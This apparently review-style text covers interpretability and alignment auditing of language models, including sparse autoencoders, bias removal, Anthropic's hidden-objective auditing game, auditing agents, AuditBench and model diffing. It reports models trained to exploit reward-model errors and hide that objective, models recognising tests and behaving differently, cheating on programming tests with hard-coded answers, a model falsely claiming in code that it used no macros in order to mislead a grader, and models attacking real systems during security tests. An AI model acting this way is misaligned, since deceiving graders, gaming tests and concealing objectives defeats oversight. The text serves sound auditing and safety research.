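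In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) tested whether several SAEs work better than one. In "naive bagging", they trained eight SAEs from different random starting points and averaged their reconstructions. In "boosting", they trained each new SAE to reconstruct what the previous ones had missed. They compared both methods with a single SAE that had as many features as the eight together. For the bias test, they ablated the 20 features most closely linked to gender in Pythia-70M.

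| Professions | Single large SAE | Naive bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor, nurse | 0.047 | 0.021 | 0.066 |
| Architect, journalist | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Surgeon, psychologist | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
| Attorney, teacher | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.029 |

Bagging had the lowest score for every pair, although its features were about as easy to describe as those of the single SAE. Bagging's description score was 0.857 on Pythia-160M and 0.799 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.852 and 0.805 for the single SAE. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that bagging produces many copies of the same gender feature, so ablating 20 features leaves other copies active. If so, features can be easy to describe even when ablating them removes only part of the bias. However, the description scores and bias scores come from different models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

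All of these scores are very low. Even boosting recovered less than 7% of the lost accuracy for professors and nurses, while SHIFT recovered 86% on the same model and the same two professions. SHIFT ablated 55 features chosen from every layer, whereas Gadgil and colleagues ablated 20 from layer 4. The choice of layers and the number of features removed may matter more than the kind of SAE.

### When a perfect SAE scores worse

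Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the score for removing spurious correlations on artificial activity built from 16,384 features. Because these features were known, unlike those of a real model, Chanin could measure how closely an SAE's directions matched them. Chanin trained 35 SAEs and compared this match with their scores.

SAEs closer to the ground truth tended to score higher with ten features ablated (rank correlation 0.65) but lower with 500 ablated (−0.64). Chanin also built an ideal SAE from 4,096 of the true features, with exactly the right activations. Even with ten features ablated, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. In Gemma 2 2B, a real model, the score with 500 features ablated fell as SAE training continued.

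The number of ablated features might explain the reversal. If a good SAE represents gender with five features, ablating 500 removes 495 others, and some of those may carry information about profession. A worse SAE that spreads gender over hundreds of features would lose less of that information. A person using SHIFT avoids this problem by ablating only the features that look irrelevant to profession, however many there are.

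Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the score, though *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) still used it in November. The recommendation is reasonable for ranking SAEs, but an auditor who wants to remove a bias cares about accuracy on balanced data for its own sake. For that auditor, the result also means that more accurate features can produce a worse repair when the rest of the procedure stays fixed.

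### Interpretability and steering

The largest study of whether interpretable SAEs are also more useful tested steering instead of bias. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs, covering every combination of three language models, five SAE designs and six sparsity levels. They scored each SAE's interpretability with a version of Paulo and colleagues' detection test for feature descriptions. To score steering, they turned up features while a model followed instructions, and another language model rated how well the answer expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so one poor rating pulls the whole score down.

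They then checked, for every pair of SAEs, whether the more interpretable one was also better for steering. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in which the interpretability and steering rankings agree minus the share in which they disagree. Over all 4,005 pairs, τ was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Excluding ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

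The relation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a τ of 0.54, and there was no clear relation among the least sparse ones. It also varied between designs, from 0.42 for one to −0.20 for another, but these figures are rough because each design had 18 SAEs.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much turning them up changed the model's confidence in its next word. This improved steering by 53% over Arad and colleagues' output score, and the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. They conclude that interpretability is irrelevant for the features that steer best. But their second analysis compares interpretability with each SAE's *gain* from the selection. An SAE whose features already steered well had less to gain, so the near-zero correlation is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it seems.

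Steering is also an imperfect proxy for removing bias. In the medical models, one feature had a strong steering effect but contributed little to the race gap. Similarly, an SAE that works well for steering could be poor at removing bias.

### Cues that a simpler classifier also reveals

SAEs might still help an auditor notice a bias. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) gives an example from a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's. One SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B did this well, with an AUROC of 0.82, but it was mostly active on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers then checked the dataset and found a spurious correlation, with AI texts more often ending in a full stop and human texts more often ending in a space.

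The researchers then tried the same thing without an SAE. They trained an ordinary logistic regression probe on the model's activity and ran it over 2.8 million tokens of general text. The probe was most active on punctuation, which pointed to the same fault.

Their main experiment was a broader version of this comparison. They collected 113 classification tasks and tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard kinds of probe improved performance. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data, so that SAEs wouldn't look better just because the researchers had tried more methods and reported the luckiest one. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was picked for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. Adding them didn't improve the average when data were scarce or the classes unbalanced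 either. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes did no better when some labels were wrong and often did worse on texts unlike the training data.

SAEs did have some advantages. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one SAE feature was considerably better than logistic regression at classifying sentences whose labels were apparently wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues also note that a probe gives a single direction, whereas an SAE can divide a decision among several features, each with its own examples. This matters for SHIFT, which has to remove some of the features the classifier uses and keep others. A probe can find one obvious cue, such as full stops, but it wouldn't separate 67 contributing features into those about gender and those about work.

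### How much feature descriptions help a judge

An explanation can be accurate without helping anyone make a better decision. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure an explanation's value by how much it improves decisions. In one experiment, they trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. A judge had to decide which kind of model had continued an input text, given the text, the continuation, and sometimes descriptions of the one to five most important SAE features.

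Their framework compares the judge with an ideal reader who knows exactly how often each kind of evidence occurs with each model. If guessing gives 50% accuracy and the ideal reader would reach 70%, the information is worth 20 percentage points. A judge whose accuracy rises from 55% to 59% with the descriptions has gained 4 points from them.

For the ideal reader, three feature descriptions contained nearly all the useful information. The actual judge showed no measurable gain from one or two descriptions, but gained 2 percentage points from three and 4 from five. It still fell well short of the ideal reader, so it failed to use some of the evidence in the descriptions.

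The judge was a language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for a person. The result shows that one model with one set of instructions made little use of the descriptions, but not how much people would gain from them, or whether practice or a stronger model would help. Qwen3-14B had also written the descriptions, so they may have suited it better than they would a human auditor. But it was asked only whether the model it was judging was "toxic/harmful", and wasn't told that there were two models with different training data. A person who knew that might have looked for other signs.

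The judge also saw only one text at a time, whereas an auditor can combine many. If a judge were right on 54% of single texts from either model, and its errors were independent, a majority vote over 1,001 texts would be right more than 99% of the time. Real errors are probably not independent, because a misleading feature description could confuse the judge on every text where it appears. Still, a gain of 4 points per text could help an audit more than it seems.

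### Suspecting gender in advance

Marks and colleagues describe SHIFT as a way to remove an unwanted cue without knowing beforehand what it is. This is right in principle, because the person reading the features only has to judge whether each one is relevant to the profession. But the researchers who judged the features had also planted the gender bias, so they knew what they were likely to find. Their experiment doesn't show whether someone who had never thought of gender would have rejected the same 55 features.

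Gender is unusually easy to recognise, at least when a feature responds to words such as "she" or "her". A feature for looking after sick relatives would be harder to classify, since it could be evidence of nursing experience or a hint that the person is a woman. The automated versions of SHIFT depend even more on knowing to look for gender, since one needs gender labels to find the features and the other asks the judge about gender by name. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that a test built on concepts chosen by people can overlook important features.

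As in the medical models, an auditor who suspects the right bias can still miss a feature because its label is wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified Italian subjects almost perfectly (AUROC 0.989), but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone checking a professor classifier for nationality bias would probably have judged the feature relevant and kept it.

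Checking the repair also requires an auditor to suspect gender beforehand, since otherwise they would not know which biographies to collect. Anyone with enough balanced, labelled biographies could train the oracle instead, so SHIFT is most useful when such data are missing, as was MAIA's choice of neurons. But a check needs far less data than training. With 200 biographies of female professors and male nurses, an accuracy of 85% would have a standard error of only 2.5 points.

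## A blind audit of a model with a hidden objective

In the experiment with professors and nurses, the people who judged the features had planted the gender bias themselves. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a game in which different people did these two jobs. One group of researchers trained a language model to pursue an undesirable objective. Four other teams, who knew nothing about the training, then tried to work out what was wrong with the model.

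### A model trained to exploit its grader

Developers train assistants such as Claude partly with a reward model, a second network that predicts human ratings. The assistant learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model makes systematic errors, the assistant can raise its score by exploiting them.

The researchers invented 52 such errors. In one, reward models give high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even if the dish is an omelette. The researchers then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku in two stages. In the first, the model learned from many synthetic documents that presented the errors as fact and were written to look like blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts. This stage did not make the model exploit the errors. In the second, the researchers reinforced behaviour that exploited 47 of the 52.

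The researchers reinforced 47 of the 52 behaviours and held back the other five to check whether the model had learned more than separate habits. The 52 behaviours have only one thing in common, the claim that reward models like them. The trained model also exploited errors it had not been reinforced for exploiting, so it seems to have learned a general rule of doing whatever reward models rate highly. Anthropic calls this objective "reward model sycophancy".

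At first the model readily stated its objective when asked, so the researchers also trained it never to reveal the reasons for its behaviour.

Each of the 52 behaviours is a systematic bias in the descriptive sense, and an auditor could measure it from outputs alone, for example by counting savoury recipes that contain chocolate. But measuring all 52 behaviours separately would not reveal their common cause, which the teams had to find.

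### What the four teams found

The teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data. Three could examine a representative sample of the data, and the fourth received none. After some open-ended investigation, the organisers told the teams about one of the 52 behaviours. Each team had to explain what caused that behaviour and list everything else the model did for the same reason. To win, a team had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and identify all 52 behaviours.

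The three teams with training data won. In the best-performing team, a single researcher found the decisive documents after 90 minutes.

Behavioural tests produced many clues. In conversation, the model put chocolate in a sushi recipe and explained vaguely that it added depth of flavour. When asked to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Some auditors wrote the beginning of the model's answer as a private note about what it should remember not to mention. The model sometimes completed the note with a reminder not to mention reward models.

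Anthropic researchers who knew the hidden objective later studied eight techniques. One was to have the model write the user's side of a conversation as well as its own, because it had been trained to keep the objective secret only on the assistant's side. This was only marginally effective. Having the model narrate a passage about the assistant worked much better.

The full answer came from the training data. Documents about reward-model errors were a very small part of that data, but a team that found them could read the list of errors in them or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject.

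This does not prove that auditors need training data. Even if access to the data made no difference, there was a one-in-four chance that the one team to fail would be the team without it. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams, and notes that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that fully explains what is wrong with a model.

The synthetic documents made the model easier to audit in another way. When the researchers had it write from an empty prompt, 2.4% of the texts revealed information about the errors. Generating 100 such texts would have given an auditor a 91% chance of seeing at least one that did. Anthropic attributes this to the way it trained the model, and expects the rate would have been close to zero if the documents had been mixed into the original training data.

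The game also does not show how often auditors would accuse a benign model, because no team received one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two benign models as a control. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the benign ones. This task was easier in one respect, because the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they did.

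### From one feature to the objective

The researcher began the 90-minute search with inputs such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the SAE features that became active on them. One feature was most active on training passages about errors in reward models. The researcher found the synthetic documents through those passages, and they described the errors that explained the model's odd answers, including the chocolate.

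The researcher's sentence and the documents are both about AI systems that behave in unintended ways, so the feature may simply have responded to their common topic, although the method first looked like a way to extract knowledge that the model was hiding. To check, Anthropic tried semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query and does not use the model's internal activity. With the same sentence as the query, it found the documents just as well, so the team could have won without the feature.

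The feature alone was also not enough to establish the objective. After the first stage of training, the model had learned about the 52 errors but did not exploit them. It probably already had much the same feature, with the same passages among its strongest examples. An auditor who inferred the objective from the feature would have been wrong about that earlier model, just as an auditor of the invented Model A would be wrong to infer religious bias from its idle religion unit. Only the final model's behavior could show that it exploited the errors.

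SAEs do better in an example that starts from the behaviour. Suppose an auditor notices chocolate in an omelette recipe and searches the training data with the recipe as the query. The search finds only other recipes. But the SAE features active while the model writes the recipe include some about cooking and some about reward-model errors. By switching these features on and off, Anthropic showed that they helped cause the model to add the chocolate. Semantic search can't provide that evidence, because finding a document doesn't show that it influenced a particular answer.

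Still, the test was not blind, because the researchers knew which features mattered. An auditor would have had to pick them out from the ones about eggs and butter. An auditor might also have written a better query. The synthetic documents discuss AI systems that put chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong, so searching for a description of that habit might have found them. The features may therefore be more useful for showing what caused an answer than for finding the documents.

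### Agents that replay the game

A person can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) tested three kinds of agent built on language models, which can restart a game from the same point as often as researchers like.

| Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator, working alone | solve the 2025 game | 13% of attempts |
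| Investigators with pooled findings | solve the 2025 game | 42% of attempts |
| Evaluation agent | build a test that distinguishes models with and without a given behaviour | 88% of runs |
| Red-teaming agent | find planted behaviours without knowing what they are | 7 of 10 |

The investigator could chat with the model, analyse training data and use interpretability tools. In another model, an internal feature led the investigator to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and it confirmed this by testing the model's answers. But investigators working alone tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many at once and had another agent combine their findings.

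Pooling tripled the success rate, but ten independent investigators would be expected to do better. If each investigator had an independent 13% chance of finding the answer, the chance that at least one found it would be 43% with four investigators and 75% with ten. Either the investigators often failed for the same reasons, or the outer agent sometimes lost the correct answer when it combined their findings. The success rate may also be lower on an unfamiliar problem, because Anthropic used this game to develop the agents as well as to test them.

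The evaluation agent's task is closest to a bias audit. Somebody names a behaviour, and the agent designs and runs a test of how often a model shows it. Most of its failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The red-teaming agent isn't told which behaviour to look for, so it holds hundreds of conversations in parallel to see how the model behaves. Ten planted behaviours are too few for a precise detection rate, because finding 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. The agent also flags many conversations that are only potentially worrying, which a person has to review.

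The investigators' results suggested that both interpretability tools and semantic search were key to solving the game. (In a later benchmark, Anthropic compared auditing tools on 56 models with planted behaviours.)

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave auditing agents the same model and a natural language autoencoder, which describes the model's internal activity in words. These agents identified the cause more effectively than agents with other tools. They could do so without the training data, which the 2025 team had failed to do, and the autoencoder had not been trained on the synthetic documents either. This result supports internal methods better than the original 90-minute search did, because an auditor without documents cannot use semantic search. However, the model's unusual training may also have made its hidden objective easier to read from its internal activity.

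### Why auditors want to look inside

Safety tests mostly check whether a model behaves badly. Anthropic argues for alignment audits on the grounds that a model can pass such tests for the wrong reasons. An assistant that tries to help its users and one that tries to get high scores from a reward model will give the same answers wherever the reward model is right. If their answers differ on one request in 1,000, a test with 200 typical requests has an 82% chance of missing the difference. The difference could still matter a great deal, because a new situation may contain many more such requests.

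A second reason is that a model may recognise a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it doesn't recognise as tests, and never when it recognises one. If it recognises 90% of an auditor's tests, the auditor will see it misbehave in only 1% of them. The auditor could correct for this by dividing that rate by the share of tests the model didn't recognise, but the share may be hard to measure because a model's written output doesn't always show whether it recognised a test.

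One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will resort to blackmail in a simulated workplace, where it learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning showed no suspicion that the situation was artificial. But the natural language autoencoder's description of the model's internal activity included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the description is accurate, Claude's restraint is weaker evidence of what it would do in a real office.

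*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability could itself be a form of evaluation. It could find the causes of known faults, detect faulty reasoning behind acceptable answers, and predict failures that no existing test covers. The paper's main condition is that claims about a model's internals be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

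They illustrate the problem with a model that translates "the doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. The translation is acceptable because the doctor's gender is not given in the English sentence and Spanish grammar requires one, but the model may have chosen the masculine form because the person is a doctor. Suppose a single neuron determines the choice, and that in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. The neuron could then be tracking either the profession or the gender, and no training example could distinguish the two. The model is biased if the neuron tracks the profession, but the neuron is working correctly if it tracks gender already given in the text.

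Sentences about female doctors and male nurses would separate the two readings. Lee and colleagues argue that an interpretation that passed such checks could reveal bias in a single translation, whereas behavioural tests can measure it only over a set of sentences. This would improve on Δ, which measures how often an attribute changes decisions but not whether it was the reason for a particular one. But the example assumes that one neuron determines the output, and the experiments on GPT-2 XL found no single neuron with that much influence.

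Lee and colleagues rate four families of current methods, and none meets all three standards. They give SAEs a "maybe" for falsifiability and prediction but a failing mark for reproducibility, partly because the features an SAE finds depend on the text used to train it. In one case they cite, a refusal feature found with chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text. Their paper therefore argues for what interpretability could contribute if it improved, but it offers little support for trusting a feature label today.

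### Checking an internal reading against behaviour

Nobody can directly observe whether a model "believes" it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect such a belief and checked whether the autoencoder's descriptions changed too. They compared safety and capability tests with ordinary use, rewrote test scenarios to make them more realistic, and steered the model's internal activity. Signs of test awareness in the descriptions rose and fell as they had predicted, even in conversations where the model rarely mentioned a test.

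For each conversation, they took descriptions at 50 random points in the model's responses and counted the conversation as "aware" if any of them mentioned a test. This rule magnifies small error rates. If 1% of descriptions mentioned a test by mistake, and the errors were independent, 39% of conversations would count as aware. Ordinary conversations are needed to measure this problem. Of 50 conversations from the programming tool Claude Code, two (4%) counted as aware, and both were about designing tests.

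A research digest, *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, reports that the rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 tests, including seven in which the model never mentioned a test. Rates only slightly above 5% are weak evidence, because the rate for ordinary use was 4% and a count of two in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The rewriting and steering experiments are more persuasive because their results don't depend on the threshold.

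In another experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added a line of code to its instructions indicating that even numbers earned a reward, it almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. This paired comparison of the model's behaviour is enough to show that the added line changed its answers, even without internal readings.

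The autoencoder's descriptions suggested a reason, since they mentioned the reward for even numbers and a possible alignment test. To check this, the researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers led to a penalty, converted the edit into a steering direction, and applied it to the model. The model then gave odd answers more often than it did when steered in a random direction. The descriptions thus led to a more specific claim than the paired comparison had, but the evidence for that claim was again a change in the model's answers.

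### How developers use internals now

Anthropic used these methods when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the autoencoder's descriptions kept referring to Russian, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so the word was not the cause. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

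Automated tests had shown that the model sometimes ignored its tools' results, and SAE features helped in investigating why. In one example, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. This could look like deception to an auditor, and the autoencoder's descriptions did refer to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. The descriptions also suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool.

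The researchers then traced how SAE features contributed to the answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active from the original problem onwards, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 that came from the tool's result. Here, descriptions of individual features did help to explain one answer, but behavioural tests had already found the problem, and the features did not show how often the model ignored its tools.

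Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its published report on the model, describes a case that is harder to settle. The model was told to complete a task without macros, but it used one and added a line to its code saying it had not. An auditor can tell from the code alone that the line is false. According to the autoencoder's description, the line was also meant to mislead whoever graded the task. If so, the false statement was deliberate, but the model's intent is much harder to confirm than its use of a macro.

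Interpretability teams have also changed their priorities. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had shifted from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models towards practical safety problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and explain how these work together. It now focuses more on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

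Lindsey's main reason is that written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

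Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared models' neurons before and after extra training, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the training had introduced. Their method narrows the search to neurons that changed, but it requires a copy of the model from before the extra training.

Lindsey also cites a growing need to investigate incidents, including several in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that the model cannot solve within the rules, so auditors can see whether it breaks them.

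## Comparing audit tools on models with planted behaviours

The hidden-objective game used a single model, so its results can't show which tools help auditors in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted behaviours in 56 models and had the same agent audit all of them, each time with different tools.

### Fifty-six models that hide what they do

The models have 14 behaviours between them. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation, and others depend on the context. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, and another slightly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. An auditor could measure the bias towards Anthropic's researchers with a paired test that changed only the user's employer, but would first have to think of testing whether the employer matters.

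The researchers planted each behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. They trained one version on conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, and the other on synthetic documents about a fictional assistant that behaves that way, much as in the 2025 game. At that stage, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. The researchers therefore trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. The simpler method had the model imitate conversations without confessions. The other, called KTO, also gave it confessions as examples to avoid. Combining the two planting methods with the two methods of preventing confessions gives four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total.

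The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the model under study, and in 12 of the 13 settings it also had another tool. It made 16 attempts for each combination of model and setting. Each attempt ended with up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and counted as a success if any guess was right.

Allowing ten guesses makes the score generous, because a developer who received such a report might have to check nine false leads to find the true one. The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms on normal models, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour.

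### Black-box tools did best

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best black-box tool. The most effective tools had a second language model write many varied inputs, ran the audited model on all of them, and gave the agent the whole collection to read.

The white-box tools included SAE features, activation oracles, steering and the logit lens, which shows the words a model would produce if a middle layer were its last. Their value depended on how the researchers had trained the model. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, which were trained on documents and then by imitation, but the best black-box tools still did better. White-box tools lowered the success rate by 3.8 points on the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and then with KTO. SAEs gave little benefit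 overall.

Few tools helped on that hardest group. Nine of the 12 scored below ordinary chat, and the best was 2.1 points above it. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of attempts in the easiest group and 22.2% in the hardest. This 29-point gap is larger than the gap between ordinary chat and the best tool.

White-box tools did not do relatively well on the hardest models, even though the training against confession only taught the models what to write and did not reward them for hiding information in their internal activity. This is a setback for these particular tools, but it doesn't rule out better ones.

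A black-box tool helped the agent find the bias towards Anthropic researchers. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this bias, and no white-box tool helped. The black-box tool had the model write the user's messages, and the invented users often said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. It found the bias in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

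That clue probably came from how the researchers planted the bias. The training texts were full of references to Anthropic researchers, so the model mentioned them more often.

### Good evidence that led nowhere

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent by asking a language model that knew the hidden behaviour whether the tool's output contained evidence of it. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap, and two results with SAE features illustrate it.

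One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With ordinary chat, the agent noticed this in 1 of 16 attempts. With the SAE tool, the agent received a list of features that were active on 50 fixed prompts, excluding features about grammar and formatting. The list included AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared, and succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts. If the tool had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.6% of the time, though the researchers picked this example from many comparisons. The agent succeeded 14 times with activation oracles and 15 times with each of two black-box tools.

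Another model cheated on impossible programming problems. It wrote code that returned the answers the tests expected, and presented this as a complete solution. Here too the SAE features were accurate. One was labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". But the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and didn't check for hard-coded answers.

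In both cases, the feature labels described a topic. For AI regulation, that was nearly enough to find the bias, because a few questions about the topic bring it out. The programming label doesn't indicate what the model does wrong, and a programming assistant that doesn't cheat could easily have the same feature. To get from the label to the behaviour, the agent had to guess that the model cheats, give it a problem with no solution, and read the code. Part of the tool-to-agent gap therefore comes from the difference between describing a feature and making a claim about the model's behaviour.

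Black-box evidence can also mislead an agent. One model's replies became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries from an automated testing tool described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. Agents that read such summaries also questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. On the easiest group, this tool lowered the success rate by 5 points. Steering the models towards honesty lowered it by 11, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

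Agents sometimes ignored a useful tool. In two-thirds of the attempts that offered one of the simpler black-box tools, the agent never used it. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow with more capable agents, which might make better use of their tools.

Later work has improved the tools while keeping the same agent. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an adapter, a small set of additional weights that makes a model report what it has learned to do. With AuditBench's standard investigator, the adapter outperformed every other black-box and white-box method. It reports a behaviour instead of a topic, which may make its output easier for an agent to use. But an adapter has to learn from other models with known behaviours, and *WaXup* (2026) found that a standard adapter trained on 520 such models quickly memorised them. *WaXup* tries to prevent this by averaging models'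 weights to create more varied training examples.

### Which facts a decision depends on

A stronger reader doesn't necessarily make SAE features useful. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) gave the tools' outputs to GPT-5.1 so that any failure would be less likely to be due to a weak reader. They trained 720 copies of Google's Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten stated facts. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of those facts.

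The researchers also trained a third of the models to explain their decisions honestly and a third to give false explanations, which named only facts that the rule didn't use. The remaining third learned no explanation. GPT-5.1 received ten decisions and the output of one tool, then wrote its best guess at the rule. GPT-4.1 applied that guess to 90 new cases. The table gives the percentage of new cases that GPT-4.1 predicted correctly.

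| Added to the ten decisions | No explanation | Honest explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

Asking the model to explain itself worked best when its explanations were honest. Otherwise, only gradient-based tools helped. The best was relevance patching, which estimates how much each fact contributed to the decision. It beat using no tool by about 4 to 6 points when there were ten decisions to learn from, and by about 10 points when there were only three and the model gave no explanation or a false one.

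Zhong and colleagues then left GPT-5.1 out and checked whether a tool's scores could separate the facts in the rule from the others. The gradient-based scores had an AUROC above 0.79. Scores based on SAE features had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance, and GPT-5.1 could not have recovered information that those scores didn't contain. Like the religion unit in the invented Model A, a feature described as "price" is active when the text mentions a price, whether or not the decision depends on that price.

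The researchers also had Claude Code spend about 25 hours trying to build a better interpretability agent. It tested 78 versions, including several with SAE features, for about $600. The final version scored 80.6% on kinds of decision that Claude Code hadn't used during development, compared with 79.2% for relevance patching, a difference well within the margin of error. Most of the gain came from organising the same evidence better, and Claude Code found no new kind of evidence.

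Pando is still an easy test in one respect, because the possible causes are ten labelled facts. An auditor of real loan decisions doesn't start with such a list.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

When a developer has trained a model further, an auditor can look for what changed instead of examining the whole model. This is called model diffing. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons before and after training, and researchers have also compared models' answers, the probabilities behind those answers, and SAE features.

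Comparing answers is the simplest method, but it can miss a bias completely. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two versions of this method on a model trained to assume that the user is female. One used a language model to compare the answers, and the other used an SAE. Both detected that the answers had become shorter and less detailed, but neither detected the assumption about gender, which never appeared in the answers because few of the prompts gave the model an opportunity to express it.

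The probabilities contain more information. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run the old and new models on the same ordinary text and compare the scores they give to each possible next token. For a token *v* after a text *x*, the change is

*d*(*v*, *x*) = *s*new(*v*, *x*) − *s*old(*v*, *x*)

where *s* is the model's logit for the token. At each position in the text, the method picks out the tokens with the largest increases. It then counts how often each token appears among them and gives the auditor the most frequent ones.

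Suppose that training on false facts about baking raises the logit for "cake" by 1 at every position. A probability of 1 in 100,000 would become about 2.7 in 100,000. In 10,000 tokens of the model's writing, the expected number of times "cake" appears would rise from 0.1 to 0.27, which no reader would notice. But "cake" would go to the top of a list of tokens ranked by how much their logits rose.

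On models with injected biases, a single pass of this method found tokens related to more than a third of the biases, without anyone having to suspect those biases beforehand. This is a good result for a method that needs no access to internal activity. However, it needs the earlier model and the scores for all tokens, which companies seldom give to outsiders.

The list may also show how researchers planted a behaviour. Kocher and colleagues grouped the changed tokens of a model that had learned false facts about cakes and programming. As expected, one group was about baking and another about code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic training documents. A model that had acquired a bias naturally wouldn't have that third group.

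Other methods look for features that exist in only one of the two models. A crosscoder is similar to an SAE, but learns a shared list of features from the activity of both models. A feature that has a large effect on the reconstruction of one model's activity and a small effect on the other's presumably belongs to the first model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports finding features with a causal effect on the planted behaviour in all ten models it tested. Three comparison methods based on SAEs found such features in four to six of the models.

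A feature can also look new only because of how the dictionary learned it. Shi and colleagues describe a toy model with known shared and unshared factors. An apparent difference between the models showed up when the crosscoder had 1,024 entries for 700 factors, but disappeared with 4,096 entries for 450 factors. Another precaution, described in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, is to retrain an SAE in stages, changing the model and the data separately. Features that appear only with both the new model and the new data are more likely to come from the training itself.

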